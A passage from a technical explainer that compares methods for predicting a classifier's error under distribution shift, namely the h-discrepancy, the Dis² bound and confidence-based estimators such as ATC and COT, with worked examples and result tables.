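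They use BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each pair of text segments into numbers in three ways. A-BERT averages the model's internal states, P-BERT takes its single pooled output, and S-BERT uses SentenceBERT, a version of the model built to represent sentences. They then train either a linear classifier or a small neural network on these numbers. Each triple of source, target and trained classifier is one data point, and the regression they report has 2,428.

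For each of the three representations, fiction and how-to guides had the highest average target error among the GUM genres, and academic writing and biographies had the lowest.

### Correlations with the error-gap

The comparison statistics come from *two-sample tests*, which check whether two samples come from the same distribution.

- *FRS*, the Friedman–Rafsky statistic, links all source and target points in the shortest possible tree and counts the links between points of the same sample.
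- *Energy* compares the distances between the two samples with the distances within each.
- *MMD*, or maximum mean discrepancy, makes the same comparison with a measure of similarity.
- *BBSD* is MMD applied to the classifier's output scores instead of its inputs.

The table gives each statistic's rank correlation with the error-gap.

| Transfers | FRS | Energy | MMD | BBSD | h-discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
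| All | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| PDTB labels | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| RST-DT labels | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| News targets | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Other targets | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Same distribution | 0.09 | 0.57 | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Different distributions | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

The h-discrepancy has the highest correlation in every row, and its lead is largest where the other statistics do worst. Its linear correlation over all transfers is 0.76, compared with 0.50 for FRS, the next best. Using the classifier does not by itself explain this lead, since BBSD also uses it and has the lowest correlation overall.

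The pairs in the "same distribution" row are random halves of one dataset, so they have no real shift, and the error gap in them comes from overfitting. FRS and MMD, which are designed to detect shift, have almost no correlation with this gap, but the h-discrepancy has a rank correlation of 0.79 and a linear correlation of 0.95 with it. Atwell and colleagues attribute the strong linear correlation to small values of D, for which their theorem allows little bias.

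Dataset size may be another reason. A small training set makes overfitting worse, and a critic can separate two small samples more easily. The energy statistic fits this explanation, with a correlation of 0.57 in this row against −0.03 for MMD. The study's formula for the energy statistic tends to give higher values for smaller samples even without any shift, while its formula for MMD averages to zero. If size matters, some of the h-discrepancy's lead comes from predicting overfitting, which a user could measure with held-back source data. Comparing the target error with held-back source error would have removed most of this effect.

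### How far the h-discrepancy is from the error-gap

A correlation measures whether larger discrepancies go with larger error-gaps, which is useful for choosing between sources or models. It doesn't measure whether the discrepancy is close to the gap or above it. Suppose three transfers have gaps of 10, 20 and 40 points. Discrepancies of 5, 10 and 20 would correlate perfectly with these gaps but be too low every time. Discrepancies of 50, 60 and 80 would also correlate perfectly but be 40 points too high every time.

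Atwell and colleagues report neither a validity rate nor an MAE, but they use a regression to analyse the *estimation error*, which is D minus the error-gap. When the target error is higher than the source error, the estimation error equals the slack in a simple bound that adds D to the source error and ignores lambda.

The regression predicts the estimation error from the dataset, representation, type of classifier, training error, lambda and D, and from squares and products of some of these. It explains 94.4% of the variance, but this is less impressive because D is both a predictor and part of the outcome. Computing lambda also requires target labels, so a user could not apply the formula to a new, unlabeled target.

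The fit statistics also indicate how large the errors are. The reported likelihood implies that the regression's residuals have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Since the regression leaves 5.6% of the variance unexplained, the estimation error itself must have a standard deviation of about 26 points. The h-discrepancy therefore has a root-mean-square error of at least 26 points when used directly as an estimate of the error-gap, despite its rank correlation of 0.83.

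The coefficients show that the overestimate grows with D, as the theorem allows. For a network with A-BERT features, a news target from GUM and no training error, the expected error-gap on the fitted curve rises by about 30 points as D goes from 0 to 0.5, but by only about 6 more as D goes from 0.5 to 1. High values of D therefore do little to distinguish bad transfers from very bad ones. The estimation error falls as lambda rises, which also agrees with the theorem.

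Rearranging the same regression gives the expected effect of each choice on the error-gap. The table shows this effect in percentage points at the two ends of D's range, with the other features held constant.

| Change | At D = 0 | At D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| S-BERT instead of A-BERT | −2.5 | +11.2 |
| P-BERT instead of A-BERT | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| Linear classifier instead of network | +2.4 | +0.5 |
| PDTB-scheme data instead of GUM | −5.4 | −3.3 |
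| RST-DT instead of GUM | −6.0 | −12.7 |
| Non-news target instead of news | +0.3 | −2.9 |

S-BERT has the smaller gap when D is below about 0.18, and A-BERT has the smaller gap above that. Atwell and colleagues suggest that richer features help when source and target are alike but allow overfitting when they differ. GUM is the hardest dataset to transfer to, even though its classifiers train on seven genres, so variety in the training data did not make up for variety in the targets. (One sentence in their results calls a larger error-gap better, but their conclusions match the coefficients only if a smaller gap is better.)

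These comparisons hold D fixed. Switching from A-BERT to S-BERT on a real transfer would probably change D as well, so the table can't show which representation is better for a particular target. The standard errors also assume that the 2,428 transfers are independent, although the transfers reuse the same six datasets. The Durbin–Watson statistic of 1.54 gives some reason to doubt independence, since a value of 2 would mean no correlation between neighbouring errors.

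### Tests on other tasks

The later study by Sicilia and colleagues uses this same statistic as its divergence for the tested model, again with a critic that learns the model's second choice. The correlation is high on discourse data, close to the earlier result, but low on digits and object pictures, so the success on discourse parsing did not carry over to images.

That study also compared the h-discrepancy with the HΔH-divergence, which the first study did not. On discourse data, the HΔH-divergence did almost as well, although it does not depend on the model under test. The h-discrepancy's large lead over the two-sample statistics may therefore come mostly from measuring shift through classifiers and less from fixing the model.

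Evidence on measures that use only the inputs is mixed. *Domain Divergences* (2020) compares 12 measures over 130 transfers in three language tasks: tagging parts of speech, recognising names and classifying sentiment. Measures computed on modern word representations did best, but traditional ones based on word frequencies were also reliable indicators of lost performance. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) uses one traditional measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on seven tasks. For fine-tuned models, its rank correlation with one measure of lost performance was 0.73 in sentiment analysis and 0.02 in question answering. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues found that two common distances, MMD and the Fréchet distance, did not give reliable estimates of performance under shift on images.

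Later work kept the critic but changed how it is trained. Rosenfeld and Garg replaced the second-choice rule with a loss function designed for disagreement among many classes, and *ODD* revised their method in 2025.

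## The disagreement-discrepancy bound across eleven image datasets

Rosenfeld and Garg use a critic to compute an upper bound on target error, and they report how often the bound holds. They call the method Dis², short for *disagreement discrepancy*. For a model h and any other classifier g, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, g) = disagreement between h and g on the target − disagreement between h and g on the source

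The h-discrepancy of Atwell and colleagues is the largest absolute value of this quantity over a class of classifiers. Dis² keeps the sign because only a rise in error from source to target can invalidate an upper bound.

### From an identity to a bound

A model's error is its rate of disagreement with the true labels. If y* is the true labelling rule, then

target error = source error + Δ(h, y*)

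This is true by definition because Δ(h, y*) is the target error minus the source error. The user can measure the source error but needs target labels to compute Δ(h, y*).

The second step replaces the unknown labels with a critic, c, which the user trains to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on the target. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that

Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, c)

If the critic's labels were the true ones, the model's error would rise by at least as much as it really does. This claim rests on the paper's argument that nobody chooses real labels to defeat a particular model.

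If the class of critics contains the true labelling rule, y*, the best critic in the class must satisfy the assumption. Otherwise, whether the assumption holds is an empirical question for each model and shift. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which take weighted sums of the numbers the network computes from an image. They cite earlier evidence that a new linear layer on top of existing features can classify accurately even under large shifts, so the class may well contain a rule close to y*.

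The assumption must hold for the critic that training finds, which may be worse than the best one in the class. It also requires y* to be the same rule for source and target. *ODD* drops that requirement, which brings back a lambda term like the one in the classical bound.

The last step allows for finite samples. The user measures the source error and both disagreement rates on held-out samples of n_S source and n_T target examples. The proof writes the total as a sum of contributions from single examples:

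- A target example contributes 1/n_T if the model and the critic disagree on it, and 0 otherwise.
- A source example contributes 1/n_S if the model is wrong and the critic agrees with it, −1/n_S if the model is right and the critic disagrees, and 0 in all other cases.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of bounded, independent contributions is likely to fall below its expected value. Applying it gives the bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − delta if the assumption is true:

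target error ≤ source error + measured Δ(h, c) + √((n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/delta) / (2 × n_S × n_T))

The square root is the concentration term. It contains a 4 because each source contribution can vary by 2/n_S, twice the range of a target contribution in a sample of the same size, and the concentration inequality squares these ranges.

Suppose the model errs on 8% of source examples, the critic reaches a discrepancy of 25 percentage points, and delta is 1%. The source error and the discrepancy add up to 33%, and the sample sizes determine the rest of the bound.

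| Source examples | Target examples | Concentration term (points) | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.4 | 36.4% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.7 | 43.7% |
| 1,000 | 68 | 20.8 | 53.8% |
| Unlimited | 68 | 18.4 | 51.4% |

With 68 target examples, even unlimited source data would lower the bound by only 2.4 points. Some targets in Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments are this small.

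### Bounding one model instead of a whole class

Dis² has a far smaller allowance for finite samples than the classical bound. With 5,000 examples per domain and a delta of 5%, its allowance is 3.9 percentage points, compared with about 970 for the text classifiers of Ben-David and colleagues. In Dis², training fixes both the model and the critic before the user turns to the held-out samples, so the user only has to measure how that one pair behaves on them. In exchange, the user has to trust that this particular critic is pessimistic enough.

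Rosenfeld and Garg use a two-dimensional example to show that holding the model fixed would help even with unlimited data. The source points are circles and squares, and the target points are triangles, which stand for points of unknown class. One straight line separates all the source points from all the target points, and the disagreements between a pair of lines also separate them perfectly. The H-divergence and the HΔH-divergence are therefore both at their maximum, so the classical bound is vacuous for every model.

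Dis² gives different bounds for different models. Suppose the model is the line that separates the circles from the squares with the widest margin. A straight-line critic that agrees with it on the source can disagree with it on at most about half the target, so the discrepancy is about 0.5 and the bound is about 50%. Limiting the critics to straight lines excludes more complicated boundaries that could reverse every target label. If the model is a different line, a straight-line critic can agree with it on the whole source and disagree with it on the whole target, so the discrepancy is 1 and the bound is 100%.

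The bound depends heavily on which critics the user allows. With arbitrarily flexible critics, it would be 100% for both models, because source and target do not overlap. If the user allows too few, none might be as damaging as the true labels, and the bound could be too low. In the first version of their paper, Rosenfeld and Garg base the choice on the principle that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels implies low target error, then low target error is more likely than a very complicated true rule.

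### Training the critic

Gradient-based training can't maximise disagreement directly, because a count of disagreements changes in jumps. Rosenfeld and Garg use smooth substitutes. On source examples, they apply the standard cross-entropy loss with the model's predictions as the labels. On target examples, let s be the critic's score for the class that the model predicts, and let m be the average of its scores for the other classes. The loss is proportional to

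ln(1 + e^(s − m))

Minimising the loss pushes the critic's score for the model's predicted class below its scores for the other classes. The loss is convex in the critic's scores, which makes it easier to minimise, and with the right scaling it is never smaller than the count of agreements it replaces.

On held-out data, this loss gave an average discrepancy of 33.2 points, compared with 32.2 for an earlier loss from a method called D-BAT and 16.9 for an earlier negative cross-entropy loss. The lead over D-BAT is small but statistically significant. On the critics' training data, the averages were 83.3, 81.5 and 35.6 points. The critics overfit heavily, so a bound computed on their training data would have been about 50 points higher with either of the two better losses. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) later proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*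 that with more than two classes, minimising the new loss can fail to maximise the discrepancy even with unlimited data.

For each bound, Rosenfeld and Garg train critics from several starting points and with several settings, and keep the one with the largest held-out discrepancy. Picking the largest of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the discrepancy, which raises the error bound and makes it more likely to hold.

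Rosenfeld and Garg also test two kinds of input for the critic. The *features* are the numbers that the network passes to its final layer (512 in a standard ResNet-18). The *logits* are the network's final scores, one per class. Since the logits are linear functions of the features, a linear critic on the features can reproduce any linear critic on the logits. Using logits can therefore lower the largest achievable discrepancy but not raise it. A lower value tightens the bound but makes the assumption less likely to hold. They expected the logits to be enough, because the features of trained networks often vary mainly along a few directions, not many more than the number of classes.

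### Eleven datasets and five training methods

The testbed includes natural shifts, such as a change of hospital, and synthetic ones, such as added fog. Each dataset has one source and two to four shifted targets.

| Dataset | Source | Shifted targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original small photographs | A newly collected version; images altered by frost, pixelation or saturation |
| CIFAR-100 | Original small photographs | Images altered by fog, motion blur, contrast or spatter |
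| Camelyon17 | Tumour patches from hospitals 1 to 3 | Hospital 4; hospital 5 |
| FMoW | Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2013–2016; 2016–2018 |
| Entity-13, Entity-30, Living-17, Nonliving-26 | ImageNet photographs of some subclasses | Other subclasses; newly collected photographs; both changes together |
| Office-Home | Product images | Art; clip art; real photographs |
| DomainNet | Real photographs | Paintings; sketches; clip art |
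| VisDA | Computer-generated images | Two sets of real images |

The four datasets in one row belong to BREEDS, a benchmark that groups ImageNet's categories into broader classes and puts different members of each class in the source and target data. For example, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others.

Rosenfeld and Garg trained models in five ways:

- *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is ordinary training on labelled source images.
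- *FixMatch* also trains on the model's own confident predictions for unlabelled target images.
- *BN-adapt* adjusts the network's internal normalisation to the target images.
- *DANN* trains the network to produce features from which a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell source from target.
- *CDAN* does the same, but its discriminator takes the model's predictions into account as well.

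Results for DANN and CDAN appear separately because these *domain-adversarial* methods undermine the bound's assumption. The "non-adversarial" results cover ERM, FixMatch and BN-adapt, so they include more than ordinary training. The study uses only one network architecture per dataset (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121), so it can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the dataset.

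Each test case pairs a trained model with a target and appears as one point on the scatter plots. The published percentages are consistent with 90 non-adversarial cases and 60 adversarial ones.

### The main results

The table gives results from the published version of the paper, with delta at 1%. MAE and the average shortfall among violations are in percentage points.

| Critic's input | Training | Validity rate | Average shortfall among violations | MAE |
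|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Non-adversarial | 100% | No violations | 28.1 |
| Logits | Non-adversarial | 98.9% | 0.1 | 14.9 |
| Logits, no concentration term | Non-adversarial | 75.6% | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Features | Adversarial | 100% | No violations | 19.2 |
| Logits | Adversarial | 75.0% | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Logits, no concentration term | Adversarial | 43.3% | 8.9 | 6.4 |

(For the two non-adversarial logit rows, the first version gave MAEs of 15.0 and 8.3 points, and an appendix to the published paper still does.)

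For non-adversarial training, the critic on the logits is the better choice. It halves the slack of the feature version, though its bound is violated in one of 90 cases, by about a tenth of a point. The bound also remained valid and below 100% in cases where the model's accuracy had dropped by as much as 70 points. This is a large improvement over classical bounds for neural networks, which rarely get below 100%.

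A mean slack of 15 points is still large for anyone deciding whether to deploy a model. Four estimators that offer no guarantee had lower MAEs, between 6.7 and 10.9 points, but their predicted error was at least as high as the measured error in only 10% to 29% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg's abstract describes the accuracy of Dis² as "comparable to—though not better than" that of its competitors.

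### How much validity the concentration term supplies

Dropping the concentration term lowers the validity rate from 98.9% to 75.6% and raises the number of violations from 1 to 22. The critic alone therefore gives a high enough prediction in about three-quarters of cases, and adding the concentration term makes the bound valid in nearly all the rest.

The published scores also imply that the concentration term averages about 10 points. Without it, the 22 violations average 7.7 points, which together with the MAE of 8.9 points implies a mean slack of about 5 points. Including the term raises the mean slack to about 15 points, so it accounts for about two-thirds of the total.

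The bound's term for sampling error can also hide a critic that isn't pessimistic enough. With 10,000 examples on each side, sampling error would typically shift the comparison by less than one point, but the term adds 3.4 points. If the true labels were 2 points more damaging than the critic, the bound's assumption would be false, yet the bound would still almost always hold. With more data, the term would shrink and the same critic would start to produce violations. The 98.9% validity rate therefore depends on the sample sizes as well as the critics, and it might not hold for much larger samples.

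Still, the concentration term works better than a fixed safety margin. Rosenfeld and Garg replaced it with a constant chosen on ten of the datasets and applied to the eleventh, repeating this for each dataset. A constant chosen to make 90% of the cases valid gave 88.9% validity on the left-out datasets, with an MAE of 15.9 points. The concentration term gave 98.9% validity with an MAE of 15.0 points. A constant large enough to match that validity had an MAE of 19.7 points. This is probably because the concentration term is largest for small samples, where both the prediction and the measured error are noisiest, whereas a constant adds as much to a target with 10,000 examples as to one with 68.

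### The violation rate against delta

If the bound's guarantee holds, the bound may fail more often as delta increases, but the failure rate should not exceed delta. Rosenfeld and Garg varied delta from near 0 to 20% and report that the bound's failure rate in non-adversarial cases never exceeded delta. In this sense they call the bound "empirically valid all of the time", although individual bounds do fail.

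The evidence is weakest at small values of delta, where a guarantee matters most. One violation in 90 cases is 1.1%, slightly above the nominal 1%, but it would be compatible with a true rate of about 5% even if the cases were independent. They share datasets and models, so they provide less information than 90 independent cases would. Delta also refers to repeated samples from one source-target pair, so the violation rate across different pairs need not match it even if the assumption always holds.

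Marchant and colleagues reran the experiments with Rosenfeld and Garg's code on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the violation rate exceeded delta when delta was small. Some of their models were domain-adversarial, which may explain part of the difference.

### Testing the assumption with labels

The target error exceeds the source error by exactly Δ(h, y*), so the bound of source error plus Δ(h, c) holds if and only if the method's assumption holds, namely that Δ(h, y*) is at most Δ(h, c). Apart from sampling error, checking the bound on labelled data therefore tests the assumption directly. The classical bound lacks this advantage because it can hold by a wide margin even when lambda is much larger than the user supposed.

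Rosenfeld and Garg use this equivalence to prove that the assumption holds for particular shifts once they reveal the labels. By running the proof in the other direction, they show that if the assumption is false, then with probability at least 1 − delta the measured target error exceeds

source error + measured Δ(h, c) − √(2(n_S + n_T) × ln(1/delta) / (n_S × n_T))

A measured error at or below this threshold is therefore strong evidence for the assumption. With delta set at one in a million, a pass is close to certain proof. In the earlier example, where the first two terms add up to 33%, samples of 10,000 on each side give a square-root term of 7.4 points and a threshold of 25.6%. A measured error of 20% would show that the critic was pessimistic enough, while an error of 30% would make the test inconclusive, although the bound of 36.4% would still hold. With only 500 target examples, the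 threshold drops to 8.9%, which hardly any shifted target would meet.

The test covered the non-adversarial cases with at least 500 target examples, which excluded a little over 20% of them. The assumption passed in 55.7% of these cases for critics on the features and in 25.7% for critics on the logits. The paper's introduction says that the test proves the assumption for "more than half the datasets", but this holds only for feature critics on the larger targets. The passing cases make up about 43% of all the non-adversarial cases for features and 20% for logits, and the paper's recommended bound uses logits.

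A failed test does not show that the assumption is false. To conclude that, Rosenfeld and Garg would want the violation rate to exceed delta by a statistically significant amount, which they never saw in the non-adversarial cases. With delta at 0.1%, the logit bound had no violations, though its MAE rose to 17.4 points. The assumption has direct proof in about a fifth of the cases and no clear counterexample in the others. But in the 22 cases that depend on the concentration term, it could still fail by amounts too small for the samples to detect.

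The adversarial cases do meet the standard for rejecting the assumption. With critics on the logits and delta at 1%, the bound failed in 15 of 60 cases, where fewer than one failure would be expected.

### Why domain-adversarial training breaks the assumption

Any critic can be turned into a domain classifier. On each input, guess "source" if the model and the critic agree, and "target" if they disagree. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, the accuracy of this rule is

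(1 + Δ(h, c)) / 2

A critic with a discrepancy of 25 points thus gives a domain classifier that is right 62.5% of the time. DANN and CDAN train the network's features to make such classifiers less accurate. If no domain classifier is then right more than 52% of the time, no critic can have a discrepancy above 4 points. In the earlier example, the bound would drop from 36.4% to at most 15.4%, even if the model's target error had not dropped.

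The bound can then be far too low, as in the earlier tumour example, where the features have exactly the same distribution on source and target. A model that is perfect on the source errs on at least 30% of target patches, but the features no longer carry the information that a critic would need to imitate the true labels. Every critic that uses these features disagrees with the model equally often on source and target, so the discrepancy is zero. With 10,000 examples from each, the bound is about 3.4%.

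Real adversarial training is less thorough than this, and critics on the full features still gave valid bounds in all 60 cases. Critics on the logits gave valid bounds in only 75% of them. When the logit bounds failed, they were below the measured error by 4.8 points on average, about half the shortfall of the competing estimators when they failed on the same models.

Judged by MAE alone, the logit bound looks better with adversarial training (9.5 points) than without it (14.9 points), even though it fails a quarter of the time with adversarial training. Adversarial training shrinks the discrepancy, which tightens the bound where it had enough slack and causes violations where it did not.

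This failure is easier to guard against than most, because users know how they trained their model. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted it from the assumption alone. A user with a DANN model can switch to the feature version of the bound and accept its mean slack of 19 points. For the same reason, some caution is warranted with any training method that makes source and target features look alike. FixMatch and BN-adapt also use the target images, but the logit bound remained reliable in the group that contains them.

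### Trading safety for tightness with the validity score

Using logits instead of features tightened the bound by restricting the critic, so Rosenfeld and Garg tried restricting it further. They used principal components, the directions along which the features vary most, and kept all of them, then a quarter, and so on down to 1 in 128, which leaves four for a network with 512 features. The bounds became steadily tighter, but with very few components they fell below the measured error for a large fraction of the shifts.

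To detect this without labels, they looked at how the critic's agreement with the model on the source changed during training. With plenty of components, the agreement rose quickly to its maximum and then slowly declined. With too few, it rose slowly and unevenly, a sign that the critic could no longer easily agree on the source while disagreeing on the target. They summarise the pattern in a *validity score*:

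validity score = highest agreement / (agreement after the first pass + sum of the absolute changes up to the highest)

A pass is one run through the training data. If agreement after successive passes is 90%, 97% and 99%, the denominator is 90 + 7 + 2 = 99 and the score is 1. If agreement is 60%, 75%, 68%, 80%, 74% and 88%, the changes add up to 54 points, so the denominator is 60 + 54 = 114 and the score is 88/114, or about 0.77. Any drop in agreement lowers the score. Across the experiments, the score was roughly linearly related to the slack, and low scores went with small or negative slack.

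A user can therefore compute the bound with fewer and fewer components and keep only the results that score above a chosen threshold. Lower thresholds give tighter bounds that fail more often.

| Rule | MAE (points) | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 15 | 99% |
| Score above 0.95 | 14 | 96% |
| Score above 0.9 | 13 | 88% |
| Score above 0.8 | 10 | 73% |

Computing the score requires no target labels, but choosing a threshold requires some knowledge of how scores relate to validity. Rosenfeld and Garg designed the score after observing these experiments and describe it as simply the first measure they considered that roughly captured the pattern. The same threshold could give a different validity rate on new shifts.

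The trade-off is also poor at the lower thresholds. Going from 0.95 to 0.8 reduces MAE by 4 points but lowers validity by 23 points. A user who could accept a validity rate of about 75% would do better to keep the critic on the logits and drop the concentration term, because that combination gave 75.6% validity with an MAE of 8.9 points.

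## Accuracy estimates that carry no guarantee

The recommended Dis² bound exceeds the measured error by about 15 points on average. A user who wants a best guess instead of an upper limit can often get a closer estimate from the model's own confidence. Rosenfeld and Garg compared Dis² with four such estimators, none of which is guaranteed to predict an error at least as high as the true one.

### From confidence to predicted error

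A classifier gives each class a probability, and the largest is its *confidence* in its prediction. The model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, for instance if it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it assigns 80% confidence. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so researchers usually apply *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's scores by a single number chosen on held-out source data. Rosenfeld and Garg did this for every method, but a correction chosen on source data may not calibrate the model on the target.

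An invented example with ten source patches and ten target patches shows how the four estimators work. It leaves out temperature scaling so that the differences between the estimators are visible. The model is right on eight of the ten source patches, so its source error is 20%.

| | Confidence on each patch (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 99, 98, 97, 95, 93, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60 | 86.7% |
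| Target | 98, 96, 92, 88, 82, 78, 72, 68, 60, 56 | 79.0% |

*Average confidence* (AC) uses the model's average confidence on the target as its predicted accuracy there. Here that is 79%, so the predicted error is 21%. The prediction is correct only if the model's average confidence on the target equals its actual accuracy.

Guillory and colleagues introduced *difference of confidences* (DoC) because AC alone was unreliable. DoC predicts target accuracy by subtracting the drop in average confidence between source and target from the source accuracy. Confidence drops by 7.7 points, so the predicted accuracy is 80% − 7.7 = 72.3% and the predicted error is 27.7%. Overconfidence cancels out if it is equally large on source and target. Temperature scaling brings average source confidence close to source accuracy, so DoC then gives nearly the same estimate as AC.

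*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, counts low-confidence predictions in three steps:

1. Measure the source error, which is 20%.
2. Find a threshold that leaves the same share of source patches below it. A threshold of 75% works, because two of the ten source patches have lower confidence.
3. Apply that threshold to the target. Four of the ten target patches fall below 75%, so the predicted error is 40%.

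Rosenfeld and Garg tested a variant of ATC that replaces the largest probability with negative entropy, a measure of certainty that uses the probabilities of all the classes.

*Confidence optimal transport* (COT) also uses the class proportions. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, assign a label to every target input so that the labels have the same proportions as in the source. They choose the labels that minimize the average of 1 minus the model's probability for the assigned label, and this minimum is the predicted error.

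Suppose half the source patches contain tumour, but the model calls nine of the ten target patches healthy and reports tumour only for the patch with 98% confidence. With the model's own labels, the average estimated error would be 21%, the same as AC's prediction. COT has to relabel four healthy predictions as tumour to match the source proportion, and it changes the four least confident because that adds the least error. Relabelling the patch with 56% confidence, for example, raises its estimated error from 44% to 56%. The four changes add 112 percentage points in total, or 11.2 points averaged over the ten patches, so the predicted error is 32.2%.

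### Where the optimism comes from

AC's predicted error is the lowest transport cost that any labelling could have, which is the cost of the model's own labelling. Lu and colleagues therefore call AC a very optimistic strategy, and they prove that COT never predicts a lower error than AC.

They trace much of the problem to *pseudo-label shift*, the difference between the predicted and true class proportions. In the example, if five of the ten target patches contain tumour and the model predicts tumour for only one patch, it must miss at least four, so its true error is at least 40%. On artificially corrupted photographs, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew with the pseudo-label shift.

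COT partly corrects for this. If source and target have the same class proportions, its prediction is at least half the pseudo-label shift, so at least 20% in the example. The prediction can still fall below the true error, as COT's 32.2% does here. The equal-proportions assumption also fails if tumours are more common at the new hospital. The workshop paper that first presented the method, *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), describes the formulation as "mostly based on heuristics and empirical observations".

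For ATC, the error of the estimate has a simple exact form:

predicted error − true error = share of correct predictions below the threshold − share of wrong predictions above it

ATC chooses its threshold so that the two shares are equal on the source, and its estimate is accurate on a target if they stay equal there. Suppose the model classifies one of the four target patches below the threshold correctly and three of the six above it incorrectly. The true error is then 60%, and ATC's estimate of 40% is 20 points too low.

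Garg and colleagues prove that the balance holds in a simple two-class problem. One feature always indicates the class and a second is correlated with it. Only the strength of that correlation changes between source and target. Mistakes occur only on examples where the second feature is misleading. Among those examples, high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence correct answers remain equally common, however many such examples the target contains. But if the first feature takes a much narrower range of values in the target, low-confidence correct answers become scarcer and ATC overestimates accuracy.

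### Scores on the eleven datasets

The table shows how the estimators did on Rosenfeld and Garg's non-adversarial cases. MAE and the average shortfall are in percentage points.

| Estimator | MAE | Validity rate | Average shortfall among violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |

(These figures come from the first version of the paper. The published version's differ slightly, with validity rates from 10% to 29%.)

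These estimators underestimated the error in 70% to 88% of cases, whereas an unbiased estimator would do so about half the time. Their underestimates were also larger than their overestimates. ATC's three scores imply that its underestimates were 8.4 points too low on average and its overestimates about 2.7 points too high. Underestimates account for 88% of ATC's total absolute error and 98% of AC's.

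Domain-adversarial training made the estimators even more optimistic. The validity rates of ATC and COT fell to 18%, and those of AC and DoC fell to under 2%.

Rosenfeld and Garg's scatter plots show that the underestimates of error grow as the true accuracy falls. Confident mistakes, which none of the four methods can detect, would produce this pattern. With K classes, confidence can't be lower than 1/K, so AC can't predict an error above 1 − 1/K. For the tumour task that limit is 50%, but a model that relies on a misleading cue can have a higher error. In Lu and colleagues' plots, ATC predicted errors of around 10% for some Nonliving-26 shifts whose true error was close to 100%.

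A low MAE can hide such cases. If an estimator underestimates error by 3 points on nine mild shifts and by 40 points on one severe shift, its MAE is 6.7 points, the same as ATC's in the table. Someone using the model under the severe shift would get no warning, because the predicted error is low.

The MAE also depends on which shifts a study includes. This table shows average errors, in percentage points, from Lu and colleagues' experiments. COTT, their variant of COT, counts the assignments above a cost threshold instead of averaging the costs.

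| Shift | AC | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews by other reviewers | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Nonliving-26, same subclasses | 19.3 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new subclasses | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |

Garg and colleagues also found much larger errors on new subclasses. Reported errors can differ widely between papers, even for the same method and dataset. For DistilBERT, a small language model, on the comment-moderation dataset CivilComments, Garg and colleagues report an MAE of 11.0 points for AC, while Lu and colleagues report 1.5. An MAE from one paper is therefore weak evidence of the error another user should expect.

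### Corrections learned from other datasets

Since the estimators' predictions are usually too low, a user might simply raise them. Rosenfeld and Garg tried adding a constant (a "shift") and multiplying by a constant (a "scale"). As in their test of the concentration term, they chose the constant on ten datasets and applied it to the eleventh, but this time they chose it to make a desired share of predictions valid. The table shows the results of adding a constant to ATC and COT.

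| Method | Desired validity | Validity reached | MAE (points) | Average shortfall among violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 90% | 90.0% | 11.7 | 7.2 |
| ATC | 95% | 94.4% | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| ATC | 99% | 97.8% | 30.9 | 12.7 |
| COT | 90% | 87.8% | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| COT | 95% | 94.4% | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| COT | 99% | 95.6% | 23.2 | 4.8 |
| Dis² bound | none | 98.9% | 15.0 | 0.1 |

With a 95% target, ATC matched the MAE of the Dis² bound and nearly reached the desired validity. But it overestimated accuracy in five of the 90 cases, by almost 9 points on average, whereas Dis² did so once, by 0.1 points. Raising ATC's target to 99% reduced the overestimates to two but doubled the MAE.

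The paper's appendix shows a lower MAE than Dis² for corrected COT at the 90% and 95% targets and for corrected ATC at 90%, although the main text states that the adjustment gives these estimators a higher MAE. Dis² has the advantage at high validity rates, and its failures are smaller.

Neither adding a constant nor multiplying by a factor works well for an estimator that underestimates by more as the true error grows. A constant large enough to correct predictions under severe shifts makes those under mild shifts far too high. Multiplying raises high predictions more than low ones, but predictions can be low even where the true error is highest. For example, a prediction of 10% would have to be multiplied by almost ten if the true error were near 100%.

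Garg and colleagues had already found that a correction learned on one kind of shift may not fit another. On Living-17, they fitted a line relating DoC to true accuracy, using labelled shifts with the same subclasses as the training data, and then applied it to new subclasses. The correction reduced DoC's MAE from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but uncorrected ATC had a lower MAE of 10.2.

### Failures that more data will not cure

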